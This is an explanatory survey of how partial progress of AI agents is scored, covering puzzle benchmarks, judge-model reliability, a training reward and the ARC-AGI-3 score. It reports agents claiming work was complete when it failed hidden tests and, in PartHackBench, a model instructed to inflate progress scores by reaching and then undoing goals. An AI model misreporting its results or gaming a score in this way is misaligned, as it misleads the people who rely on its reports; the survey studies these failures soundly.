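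Both explanations probably contribute, but we can't tell how much from the 70.2% and 14.1% alone. Zeng and colleagues propose separating them by starting each step from a correct reference solution, but have not yet done so. Agents can sometimes recover from a failed step. In one task, they build a program that processes Ethereum transactions and update it through 14 versions of the rules. Of the 36 runs, three passed step 13 and six passed step 14, so at least three passed the last step after failing the one before.

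The share of steps passed doesn't determine the success rate, which also depends on how the failed steps are distributed across tasks. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks of ten steps. The first completes five tasks and fails every step of the remaining five, while the second passes only the first five steps of every task. Both pass 50% of the steps, but the first agent's success rate is 50% and the second's is 0%.

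### Where runs break down

A long run can fail because the agent loses track of what it has done, reaches one step it can't do, can't recover from a mistake, or runs out of budget.

Guo and colleagues checked the records of their escape rooms for signs that agents had lost track of state. They counted how often an agent called a tool that depends on earlier tools before resolving those earlier tools. In five-node rooms, most models did this in fewer than 9% of calls to such tools. In 20-node rooms, the figure was 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro.

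Guo and colleagues also checked whether the values an agent entered came from the outputs of the right earlier tools. In the smallest rooms, most models did this in 77–90% of calls. In 20-node rooms, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 53%, and the weaker models in fewer than 20%. They conclude that agents fail mainly because they lose track of clues and intermediate results. The evidence fits, but some of these errors may occur because an agent is already stuck on one tool and, with no better option, tries the next with guessed values.

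A single hard step can lower the success rate as much as unreliability at every step does. Twenty steps with a 90% chance each give a success rate of 12%. So do nineteen steps with a 99% chance each and one with a 15% chance. In the second case, chain progress depends almost entirely on where the hard step falls. It is 87% if that step comes last and 14% if it comes first.

Each general-purpose agent in LongPuzzleBench never reached 66–80% of the levels it failed to complete, so nobody knows how many of those unreached levels it could have solved. *PuzzleWorld* examined 30 of o3's failures and found that 16 broke down at a step that needed spatial reasoning or sketching. In one of these puzzles, o3 answered all the clues but then failed to trace a path through the grid.

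An agent can complete most of the steps and still fail at the last one. In some runs in *The Amazing Agent Race*, GPT-5.4 in Codex opened at least 80% of the required pages and completed at least 80% of the tool stages. It still gave the wrong digit in half of those runs on puzzles without splits and in 68% on puzzles with splits. An error in a single value usually changes the digit.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless attribute most failures to navigation. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, they classify 47% of runs on the puzzles with splits as navigation errors and only 4% as tool errors. Their rules make this result more likely, because any failed run in which the agent opened fewer than half the required pages counts as a navigation error, whatever else went wrong, and a tool stage counts as complete if the agent called the right tools, even with the wrong inputs. In one run, the agent opened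 1 of 14 required pages and still received a full score for tool use.

Recovery requires noticing that something is wrong and doing better on the next attempt. Zhang and colleagues tested both abilities by giving GPT-5.6 Sol 24 boards of a screw-moving puzzle that it could no longer solve. Without a hint, it recovered a solvable board in 8 of 24 runs, and it failed in the others mostly because it mistook rejected moves for missed clicks. When the researchers told it that the board needed recovery, it recovered one in 23 of 24 runs. But in 153 such continuations, which included two other models and a second game, no agent completed the level. Of the 45 runs that recovered after a hint, 34 reached a new dead end.

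Running out of time explains few of the failures in Multi-step SWE, where only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of the time available. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Zeng and colleagues found that agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. For example, in a task to build a web-page layout program, only two public tests covered a certain kind of element, compared with 22 hidden tests. Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got that kind of element wrong.

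Agents also give up on puzzles before running out of time. When working without code in LongPuzzleBench, three of OpenAI's smaller models voluntarily ended 56–69% of their runs. In *The Amazing Agent Race*, fewer than 1.5% of runs used all their allowed steps, although the ten-minute time limit did stop one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which spent so long thinking that it typically finished only about one turn. It got 3.1% of the digits right on the puzzles without splits, well below the 10% expected from random guessing.

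## When does a higher progress score not mean being closer to the solution?

An agent can raise its progress score without getting closer to the solution. This can happen when the scoring rule doesn't fit the puzzle, for example when it counts correctly placed pieces that the agent will have to move again. It can also happen when a grader misreads the run and credits a milestone the agent never reached.

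### Dead ends

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. Suppose a level has four boxes, and an agent puts three of them on targets and the last in a corner without a target. If the progress score is the share of boxes in place, the agent scores 0.75 but can no longer solve the level. An agent that hasn't moved any boxes scores 0 but can still solve it. Sliding puzzles don't have such traps because, as *PACE* (2026) notes, mistakes in them are reversible.

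Adding a milestone for avoiding dead ends doesn't help much if it is one item among several. *RetroAgent* (2026), a method for training agents on feedback about their earlier attempts, includes a six-item checklist for Sokoban. The item for progress towards the goal requires at least one box on a target, and a separate item requires avoiding dead ends. A run that places one box and makes the level unsolvable can therefore meet five of the six items.

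A solver program can detect dead ends directly. The Sokoban test in *Lost in the Grid* (2026) runs a solver after every push and records why a level became unsolvable. A box may be in a corner, or against a wall from which it can't reach any target, or several boxes may block one another. Other unsolvable positions have none of these visible faults, and only a full search proves that they have no solution. When the agent plays a few moves at a time, the test stops the attempt as soon as the solver proves a dead end. This prevents the agent from placing more boxes in a level it has already lost, but it also means the agent never has to recognize a dead end itself.

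Agents often reach dead ends through moves that look like progress. In LongPuzzleBench's screw-moving game, the agent removes screws to free boards and has only a few free holes to put them in. Moving a screw without freeing a board uses up a hole, and the level is lost when no holes are free. Zhang and colleagues found that when only one hole was free, three quarters of the agents' moves filled it and lost the level immediately. On solvable levels that began with one free hole, 15 of 17 first moves did the same.

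Another of their games has the opposite problem, because some useful moves leave the score unchanged. The agent slides through a maze, painting the cells it crosses, and it can reach the last cells only by sliding over painted ones. Over the last fifth of the board, only half of the valid moves in successful attempts painted new cells, compared with 15% in unsuccessful attempts. Moves that returned to an exact earlier state made up 6% of moves in successful attempts and 30% in unsuccessful ones. A flat score near the end is therefore normal in this game, and the evaluator needs to count repeated states to tell a detour from a loop.

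### Goals that the agent has to undo

A score can also mislead when the puzzle is still solvable. For example, the progress score for a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi might be the share of disks on the target peg. An agent that moves the six smaller disks there and leaves the largest where it started scores 6/7, or 0.86. But the largest disk can't move to the target peg until the other six have left it. Moving them to the spare peg takes 63 moves, moving the largest disk takes 1, and bringing the six back takes another 63. The agent still needs 127 moves, as many as at the start.

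Counting a disk only when it and all larger disks are on the target peg fixes this, and the same position then scores 0. Once the largest disk is in place, it never has to move again, and the same is then true of the next largest, so the score never falls on the shortest route. It still isn't proportional to the number of moves made, because placing the largest disk takes 64 of the 127 moves.

Richard Korf studied this property of goals in *A Program That Learns to Solve Rubik's Cube* (Korf, 1982), starting from the General Problem Solver, an early AI program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that reaches its subgoals one at a time. The General Problem Solver works only if there is an order in which it can reach the subgoals without undoing earlier ones. In *Macro-Operators*, Korf (1985) called such a set of subgoals *serializable*. The Hanoi disks are serializable from largest to smallest,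 but not from smallest to largest.

Sometimes the choice of subgoals causes the problem, rather than the puzzle itself. Suppose an agent has to build a tower with block A on B and B on C. If it puts A on B first, it has to take A off again before it can put B on C. Korf observed that adding a subgoal for the bottom block to be on the table, and then working upwards, removes the conflict. A test designer can also remove it with WebArena-Pro's prerequisite rule, by giving credit for A on B only once B is on C.

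Korf knew of no useful order of subgoals for Rubik's Cube. Every published method disturbed pieces already in place, at least temporarily, to place others. Subgoals of the form "get one move closer to the solution" would avoid this, but the only known way to check them was an exhaustive search.

Korf also tested whether the number of correct pieces at least gives a rough idea of the distance to the solution. The smaller 2×2×2 cube has 3,674,160 positions, few enough for a computer to calculate the shortest solution from each one. The average distance was 8.76 moves and the longest was 11. Korf then tried four plausible progress scores:

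- the number of pieces in the correct position and orientation;
- one point for each correct position and one for each correct orientation;
- the number of neighbouring pairs that are correct relative to each other;
- the total number of moves each piece would need if it could move independently.

None of the scores correlated positively with the real distance to the solution. For almost every value of every score, the average distance was within 10% of 8.76 moves. The main exception was that the positions that looked closest to the solution were further from it than average. An evaluator who graded agents on this cube by correct pieces would learn almost nothing about how many moves they still needed.

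People still solve the cube, and Korf's program solved it in a similar way. It used *macros*, fixed sequences of moves that temporarily disturb finished pieces but end with those pieces restored and one more in place. For the full 3×3×3 cube, the program needed a table of 238 macros, each between 1 and 16 moves long.

The number of correct pieces is therefore a sensible measure of progress for an agent that follows this method, but only between macros. Suppose 15 of the cube's 20 movable pieces are in place, and the next macro displaces eight of them before restoring them and placing a sixteenth. An agent that runs out of moves while those eight are displaced gets an end-state credit of 7/20, or 0.35. A second agent that stopped before the macro gets 0.75, although the first may have been only a few moves from 0.80. Best-so-far credit gives both agents 0.75, which is fairer here.

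### Correct steps towards a wrong answer

Solving a logic grid doesn't require undoing anything, but a model can still get many steps right and be far from a solution. *Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles* (Tyagi, Parmar and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 274 grids without tools. GPT-4o extracted the claims in each reasoning step, such as "Sam goes with 2015" or "Sam doesn't go with 2014", and compared them with the solution. GPT-4's steps scored 0.59 on average, but it solved only 14 puzzles (5.1%).

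Tyagi and colleagues explain that correct deductions mostly came early and errors came late, where they ruined the answer. The scoring rule probably contributes too, because it gives a ruled-out pair as much credit as a confirmed one. If a grid has four possible years for Sam, an agent that rules one out at random is right 75% of the time. An agent could score well by making many safe eliminations without ever confirming a pair.

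In a trial on 60 puzzles, the researchers asked GPT-4 to write a plan before solving. The step score rose from 0.61 to 0.62, while the number of solved puzzles fell from 12 to 9. Both changes are too small to show that planning had an effect, but a developer who looked only at the step score would have kept the new prompt.

### PartHackBench: different scores for the same final state

To show that a score is inflated, it isn't enough to find a failed run with a high score, since the agent may have earned it. Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026), in *PartHackBench*, solve this problem by comparing pairs of runs that end with exactly the same progress. Their tasks take place in a small simulated database, where an agent creates, changes, deletes and restores records. Each task has three to five conditions that should hold at the end. The test for one task works as follows:

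1. The researchers take an "honest" run, which makes some of the conditions true and then stops.
2. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes another run for the same task, with instructions to get as high a score as possible from a particular scoring rule. It gets three attempts.
3. A separate program replays both runs and compares the final states condition by condition. It accepts the pair only if the same conditions hold in both, and the agent was responsible for the same ones.
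4. Only then do the researchers apply the scoring rule. The inflation is the second run's score minus the honest run's score.

Suppose a task has three conditions. One run ends with the first two true, while a second run makes all three true and then reverses the third. End-state credit gives both runs 2/3. Best-so-far credit gives the second run 1, which overstates its final progress by 0.33.

Yang and colleagues kept 18 tasks aside for the final test, and the model produced an acceptable matching run for 15 of them. Under best-so-far credit, the matching runs scored 0.252 higher on average than the honest ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.154 to 0.351. Five tasks showed no inflation, and the other ten showed inflation of 0.25 to 0.60. Two of the reported values, 0.45 and 0.267, can't be the difference between two plain shares of three, four or five conditions, so the exact average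 deserves some caution.

A second test checks whether a score falls when an agent loses progress. The researchers extended an honest run with a legal action that made at least one condition false again. They could do this in 14 tasks, leaving out the four in which the goal itself changes. End-state credit fell in all 14 tasks, while best-so-far credit fell in none.

Much of this follows from the definitions. The highest value a run has reached can't fall, so best-so-far credit can't record a loss. End-state credit depends only on conditions that the researchers had already matched, so its inflation had to be zero. Yang and colleagues say so, and treat these results as checks on the method. The experiment was needed to show that a language model with three attempts could exploit best-so-far credit in 10 of the 18 tasks, and by how much.

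The attacks came from a model told to raise the score, so they don't show how often agents do this without being asked. The simulated database has no network, no random tool failures and no concurrent users, and there were only 18 tasks, so the size of the effect in other environments is unknown.

A plain success score, which ignores partial progress, also had no inflation, but it gave every honest run 0, which was off from the run's actual progress by 0.54 on average.

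### What best-so-far credit measures

PartHackBench defines progress by the final state. This is the right definition for a database that someone will use afterwards, since a record that was correct only during the run is of no use to them. But puzzle researchers often want to know how far the agent can get, and best-so-far credit measures this better, as in the run with the reset.

That defence works only if the peak reflects ability. The highest score in a run tends to rise with the number of attempts, even when the agent is guessing. On the four-bit lock, a random guess gets half the digits right on average, and has a 5/16 chance of getting at least three of the four right. After ten random guesses, the chance that at least one was that good is

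1 − (11/16)¹⁰ = 98%.

An agent with no strategy will nearly always have a best-so-far score of 0.75 or more. Two best-so-far scores are comparable only if the agents had similar numbers of moves, and a random player given the same number of moves is a useful baseline.

### Can the grader read the run correctly?

In PartHackBench, a program reads every condition from the database without error. In other tests, evaluators have to infer what the agent achieved from a record of the run, and they have three main ways to do it.

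A *state check* of the environment is exact if the evaluator can access the state and has listed the right conditions. A *text search* looks for a word or number in the log, which takes little compute but can easily give false credit. In the five-step room, an agent that never touched the machine might list every sum and difference of its three numbers, and a search for 3913 would credit it with the machine step. A judge model can use the context to distinguish such a list from actual use of the machine, but it can misread a long log or accept an agent's unsupported claim.

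Researchers test judge models by comparing their verdicts with people's. The simple percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. A better measure is *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no more agreement than chance, and negative for less. In one check in *MM-ToolSandbox* (2026), a person and a judge model each graded the user's side of 100 runs as pass or fail. The person passed 90 runs and the model passed 79. They agreed on 77, but two graders passing runs at random at those rates would agree on 73.2% of them on average, so kappa is (0.77 − 0.732)/(1 − 0.732) = 0.14. The model failed only 4 of the 10 runs that the person failed. Late milestones in hard puzzles pose the same risk, because few runs reach them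 and a grader that always answers "not reached" can agree with people most of the time.

### DeepRed: grading from a summary

In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) built DeepRed to measure partial progress. It has ten security puzzles in which an agent has to find hidden text on a practice computer. In their preliminary tests, no agent fully solved any puzzle, so the scores depended entirely on the grading of intermediate steps.

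The milestones for each puzzle came from a published solution and were worded as results, so an agent could use any tool to reach them. Four people graded 60 runs, two per run. Each grading took several hours at first and less than an hour later on. Agreement between the two graders averaged a kappa of 0.78, so the milestones were clear enough for different people to apply similarly.

The automatic version has two stages because the logs are very long. One language model condenses the log into a summary of the agent's steps, and a second uses the summary to mark which milestones the agent reached. The researchers tried three models for the first stage and four for the second. The best combination, Gemini 3 Flash followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached a kappa of 0.72 with the human graders, close to the agreement between people. That figure may be slightly too high, since it is the best of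 12 combinations tested on the same 60 runs.

The choice of summary model mattered more than the choice of judge. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, kappa was negative for all four judges, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's kappa fell from 0.72 to −0.26. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that a weak summary can remove or distort the evidence before the judge sees it. Distortion seems more likely here, because kappa would have been 0 if the evidence had merely been missing and the judge had answered "not reached" every time. A clearly negative kappa means the verdicts tended to be the reverse of the correct ones, which could also result from a fault in how the software matched summaries to milestones.

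### Checklists with an option to abstain

In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) try to limit what a judge model can make up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a checklist for each task from the instructions and the official test program, before anyone has seen a run. Every item has to quote the instructions word for word. GPT-5.4-mini then reads the log and answers "yes", "no" or "abstain" for each item. Only tool outputs and file contents count as evidence, not the agent's own claims. The score is the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of "yes" and "no" answers.

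Leaving out abstentions avoids treating missing evidence as failure, but a run can then score high on very little evidence. A run with two "yes" answers and seven abstentions scores 1. Qin and colleagues therefore also report the share of items that the judge could decide.

In a test on 4,455 runs of office and technical tasks, the checklist score ranked a run that passed the official test above one that failed about 69% of the time, counting ties as half. A judge that gives the whole run a single mark did so 62% of the time, and a coin toss would get 50%. The checklist's advantage over the single mark is plausible but not certain, because its 95% confidence interval in a direct comparison ran from just below zero to 12 points.

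Another test checked whether the judge's labels depend on the evidence in the log. The researchers took 218 items that the judge had marked "yes", replaced the decisive evidence in the log with a plausible wrong value, and ran the judge again. The label changed to "no" or an abstention in 78% of cases and stayed "yes" in the other 22%, about 48 items.

Even a careful judge can't grade what the log doesn't contain. In one run, the log supported all nine items on the checklist, but the official test rejected the saved file. Human annotators who saw only the logs had the same difficulty, giving successful runs an average of 8.9 out of 10 for progress and failed runs 7.9. On a set of real software repairs, the checklist gave the successful and the failed run the same score in 58 of 74 pairs, and the judge abstained on 42% of the items. Qin and colleagues can add the official result as an extra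 item, which lowers the first run's score from 9/9 to 9/10, but then the score is no longer independent evidence of success.

### Judges against deliberate inflation

Yang and colleagues also gave their matched pairs to two judge models. One was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which saw the list of conditions. The other was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which worked from a checklist it had written from the instructions alone. Both resisted inflation much better than best-so-far credit did, but not as well as a state check:

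| Scoring method | Average inflation, original pairs | Average inflation, runs aimed at this method | Losses of progress noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-so-far credit | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0 of 14 |
| DeepSeek judge | 0.022 | 0.069 | 10 of 14 |
| Gemini judge with its own checklist | 0.017 | 0.048 | 12 of 14 |
| End-state credit | 0 | 0 | 14 of 14 |

The attacking model wrote the original pairs to exploit best-so-far credit. When it wrote new runs to exploit each judge instead, the inflation roughly tripled. Low inflation under attacks designed for another method is therefore weak evidence of how a judge would perform once agents are optimised against it.

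### Grading single steps

Some evaluators ask judges to grade each step of a run, so the judges must also determine when the agent made progress. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, the judge decides which subgoal each step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible at that point, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

Several studies report that model judges agree fairly well with people on judgments of this kind. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), the researchers agreed with the judge on 41 of 50 single-step checks and 43 of 50 final verdicts. *ClawTrack* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 with three people on 50 turns, each graded on four criteria, and found a kappa of 0.85 between the model and the people, compared with 0.87 among the people. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the judge and the human annotators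 agreed on whether a solution met a requirement in 89% of cases, but on which step met it in only 81%.

*AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how 20 models judged steps that people had labelled, and found that the models leaned towards positive verdicts and had trouble recognising neutral steps. Many steps in a long puzzle are neutral, such as rereading a note, so a model with this bias could count them as progress.

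Generous grading helps weak agents most. Suppose a judge recognises every milestone an agent reached, but also credits 10% of those it didn't reach. If p is the true share of milestones, the measured score is

p + 0.1 × (1 − p).

An agent that reached no milestones scores 0.10, one that reached 20% of them scores 0.28, and one that reached 80% scores 0.82. The gap between the last two shrinks from 0.60 to 0.54. This error doesn't average out over more runs.

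### Progress as a training reward

A flawed progress score does more damage when developers use it to train agents, because training favours whatever raises the score. But rewarding only success works poorly on hard tasks. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, and training strengthens the behaviour in the better attempts. If every attempt fails, all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

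Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, use partial progress to separate the failed attempts. During training, they rerun the task's official checks after every turn. If Φₜ is the share of checks that pass after turn t, the reward for that turn is

rₜ = 0.5 × (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁).

A turn that makes another check pass earns a positive reward, a turn that undoes earlier progress gets a negative one, and a turn that only looks something up gets zero. When we add up the rewards over a run, the intermediate values cancel, leaving 0.5 × (Φ_T − Φ₀). An agent therefore gains nothing overall by reaching a milestone and then reversing it, a trick that worked in PartHackBench. A successful run earns 1 additional point, so it always scores higher than a failed one.

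In one example, the agent has to move an alarm to an earlier time and switch off two others. An attempt that only reads the list of alarms scores 0. An attempt that moves the alarm but switches off only one of the others passes two of three checks and scores 0.33. A complete solution scores 1.5.

ProCredit uses the total for a run and also gives each turn credit for the rewards from that turn onwards, so a turn that makes progress gets more credit than the one after it. The researchers trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model on AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. The table gives the model sizes in billions of parameters and the percentage of 168 test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

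| Training reward | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Success plus final progress, same credit for every turn | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| ProCredit | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| ProCredit with discounting | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |

Adding final progress to the score of the whole run made no consistent difference. The improvement came from crediting progress to the turn in which it happened. This improvement was larger for smaller models. ProCredit beat the best of four training methods that reward only success by 4.1 points for the smallest model, 1.2 for the middle one and 0.2 for the largest. Ma, Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models fail less often, so crediting partial progress helps them less. In a second environment, ProCredit beat the success-only method by 2 to 4 points at every size, but there were 21 test tasks, so this lead amounts to less than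 one task.

Discounting, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes, clearly hurt performance. With a discount of 5% per turn, an early turn in a long successful run gets less credit than the same turn in a short one. The models learned to take fewer turns and did worse mainly on tasks of medium and high difficulty, which need more turns.

None of this tests a puzzle with dead ends, and ProCredit has no protection against them. In the Sokoban level with four boxes, a run that puts three on targets but makes the level unsolvable would earn 0.375, while a run that puts two on targets and leaves the level solvable would earn 0.25. On a Rubik's Cube, the first move of a necessary macro would get less credit than the later moves that restore the pieces it displaced. A reward based on the length of the shortest remaining solution would avoid both problems, but it needs a solver that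 can find that solution after every move.

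## How does ARC-AGI-3 combine completion and efficiency in one score?

The progress scores described so far measure how far an agent got but not how many moves it needed. The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on both. The benchmark is a set of 135 small video games without instructions, and an agent scores well only if it completes the levels in about as many actions as a person needs.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released the ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026. Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells that changes only when the player acts. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell, but has to find out what these actions do and what counts as winning. In the game cd82, for example, the player turns a bucket and dips it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. The names are meaningless codes because a real name could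 reveal the goal. The instructions to a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest covers only how to reply.

The player must complete the levels of a game in a fixed order. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. *Schema* (2026), a paper about an agent for these games, counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, and each game has 6 to 10. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 games private. It uses 55 of them, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and the other 55 for a yearly contest.

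### From actions to a score

ARC Prize calls the score Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes the level in a actions, the level score is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

A level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0. With a baseline of 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 scores 1 and an agent that takes 20 scores 0.25. The level score is capped at 1.15, which an agent reaches by taking about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. The equation in the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, applies the cap before squaring the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions, which would allow a level score of 1.32. However, the report's text and ARC Prize's current documentation both give 1.15 as the maximum.

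The game score is an average in which each level's weight is its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. If the game has n levels and the agent completes the first k, then

game score = min(1 + 2 + … + k, 1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + k·S_k) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n).

The minimum stops an agent from making up for levels it didn't complete by completing the early ones quickly. The benchmark score is the plain average of the game scores.

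In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15. An agent that completes the first three levels at human pace scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. If it takes twice as many actions, each of the three level scores falls to 0.25 and the game score falls to 10%, although it completed 60% of the levels.

| Run in a five-level game | Levels completed | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels with half the human actions | 60% | 40% |
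| Three levels at human pace | 60% | 40% |
| Three levels with twice the human actions | 60% | 10% |
| Five levels with twice the human actions | 100% | 25% |
| Five levels at human pace | 100% | 100% |

An agent that finishes the game slowly can therefore rank below one that never gets past level 3. The score alone doesn't show whether an agent finished slowly or stopped early, since an agent that completes all five levels with 1.58 times the human actions also gets 40%.

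An agent can score 100% without matching median human efficiency on every level, although ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* states that 100% means the AI matched or beat it on every level. In a five-level game, an agent that earns 1.15 on each of the first four levels needs only 0.7 on the fifth to reach 100%. If the baseline for the fifth level is 50 actions, the agent can take up to 59.

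ARC Prize also ends a run when the agent has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, because testing a frontier model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The technical report calls the effect on scores negligible, since a slower win would have earned less than 4% for that level. The loss may be larger, because an agent that runs out of actions on level 2 never plays levels 3 to 5, which it might have played quickly once it understood the game.

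### What counts as an action

Only moves in the game count as actions, so the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and any retries inside the model are not counted. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that each level reset adds one action.

ARC Prize uses this rule because it wants to measure how efficiently a player learns something new. The number of actions shows how much experience of the game the player needed. Blind search takes many actions, and without a penalty it can look like skill. The two best programs in a 2025 preview contest explored as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination. Counting actions also lets ARC Prize compare people with machines, which it couldn't do by counting reasoning steps because nobody can count a person's.

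A drawback of the score is that it does not account for how much computing an agent uses. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the 55 semi-private games, in September 2026, cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted. It publishes the cost of each run next to the score so readers can weigh both.

### The human baseline

The baselines come from members of the public who played at a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize gives the number of participants as 458, while the technical report gives 486, who tried 414 candidate games. In each 90-minute session, participants played games they had never seen, with one attempt per game. They received a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

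This is the basis for the claim that people can solve 100% of the games, but it doesn't mean that a typical person solves all of them. On the 25 public games, participants solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players solved r11l, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35.

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best human player's action count. The Decoder, a news site about AI, explained that ARC Prize left out the best player to avoid outliers. Critics objected that an AI playing like an ordinary person would still score far below 100%. Squaring the ratio of action counts lowers that score further. If the second-best player needs 20 actions and the median player needs 30, the median player scores (20/30)² = 44%, rather than 67%.

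The *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates two rule changes to 14 April 2026. ARC Prize replaced the second-best player with the median of those who completed the level, and raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115%.

The new baseline was introduced to reduce the effect of luck on scores. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice before they could know which route was shortest, and a wrong choice made it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions. When one very efficient player set the baseline, players who chose wrong got a low score. The cap was raised because the old one kept some players below 100% even though they beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one.

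ARC Prize reports that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. A small gain is expected for AI, because models scored so close to zero at the time that even doubling a score added very little. The gain for people is surprisingly small, unless the second-best and median players usually needed similar numbers of actions.

The new baseline can still depend on very few players. When an even number of people complete a level, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle players. Only 2 of the 12 people who tried the game sp80 completed its sixth and last level, so the slower of those two sets the baseline. That level carries 6/21, or 29%, of the game's weight.

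### The case for and against squaring

momom2, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, made the fullest case against the score. The squared ratio punishes any play below human level, the weights favour the hardest levels, and the cap hides play above human level. In momom2's view, this leaves a number that is informative only near human performance.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score at launch, 0.50%. If all 55 semi-private games had six levels, completing the first level at human pace would be worth 1/21, or 4.8%, of a game. An overall score of 0.50% could then come from either of two agents that would need very different improvements. One completed only the first level of six games, at human pace. The other completed only the first level of 52 games and took three times as many actions as a human.

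Squaring can also rank a run in which the agent misunderstood the rules above one in which it understood them, even if both reached the same level. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.7 completed one level in each of two public games but scored 2.04% in ka59 and 0.15% in ar25. These scores imply that it took 37 actions in ka59, against a baseline of about 28, and more than four times the baseline in ar25. Yet it understood the first level of ar25, seeing almost at once that objects moved as mirror images. In ka59 it wrongly believed that a click teleported its character, and acting on that belief happened to work on the first level. The second level required the real rule, and the agent did not complete it.

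ARC Prize concludes from such cases that completing an early level is a noisy signal of understanding. That is a reason to give early levels little weight, as the formula does, and not to infer much from how efficiently an agent played a single easy level.

According to the technical report, the score squares the ratio because a plain ratio is too generous. An agent that took twice as many actions as a person would get half the credit, and the score would barely separate nearly human play from clearly worse play. Replying to critics on Hacker News as fchollet, Chollet added that the score should discount brute force and reward harder levels. He also called the formula fairly standard because it follows Success weighted by Path Length, a robot navigation measure that multiplies each success by the ratio of the shortest path to the path taken. That measure doesn't square the ratio, however,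 so it is a precedent only for penalizing extra moves.

Squaring does little harm when the score is used to judge whether an AI learns new games as efficiently as people do, because an agent that needs three times as many actions clearly doesn't. It is a bigger problem for judging whether a weak agent has improved, and the share of levels completed would be a better measure of that.

momom2's sharper accusation is that the slogan of the launch, 100% for humans and under 1% for AI, came from a metric tuned to produce it. The two numbers do measure different things. The first is the share of games that at least two people solved, and the second is an average RHAE. On the RHAE scale, momom2 puts the average person somewhere between 40% and 80%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates 48% for the average tester from the logs of the public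 games. A fairer comparison in March 2026 would therefore have been about half against less than 1%, which is still a very large gap.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The gap closed during 2026. The table shows scores on the semi-private games for the models that mark the main steps.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
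| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% (setup not stated) |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For November, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and gives Claude's 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 97.72% for Claude without naming the setup. Since the standard score is 79%, the higher figure probably comes from a run with Anthropic's memory features.

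The two columns differ in how much the model can see from earlier turns. In the standard setup, the model sends an action with a written reply, and on the next turn the software shows it that reply but not the private reasoning that led to the action. When OpenAI examined the setup in July, it also found that the software dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn from its written replies and a record of recent moves.

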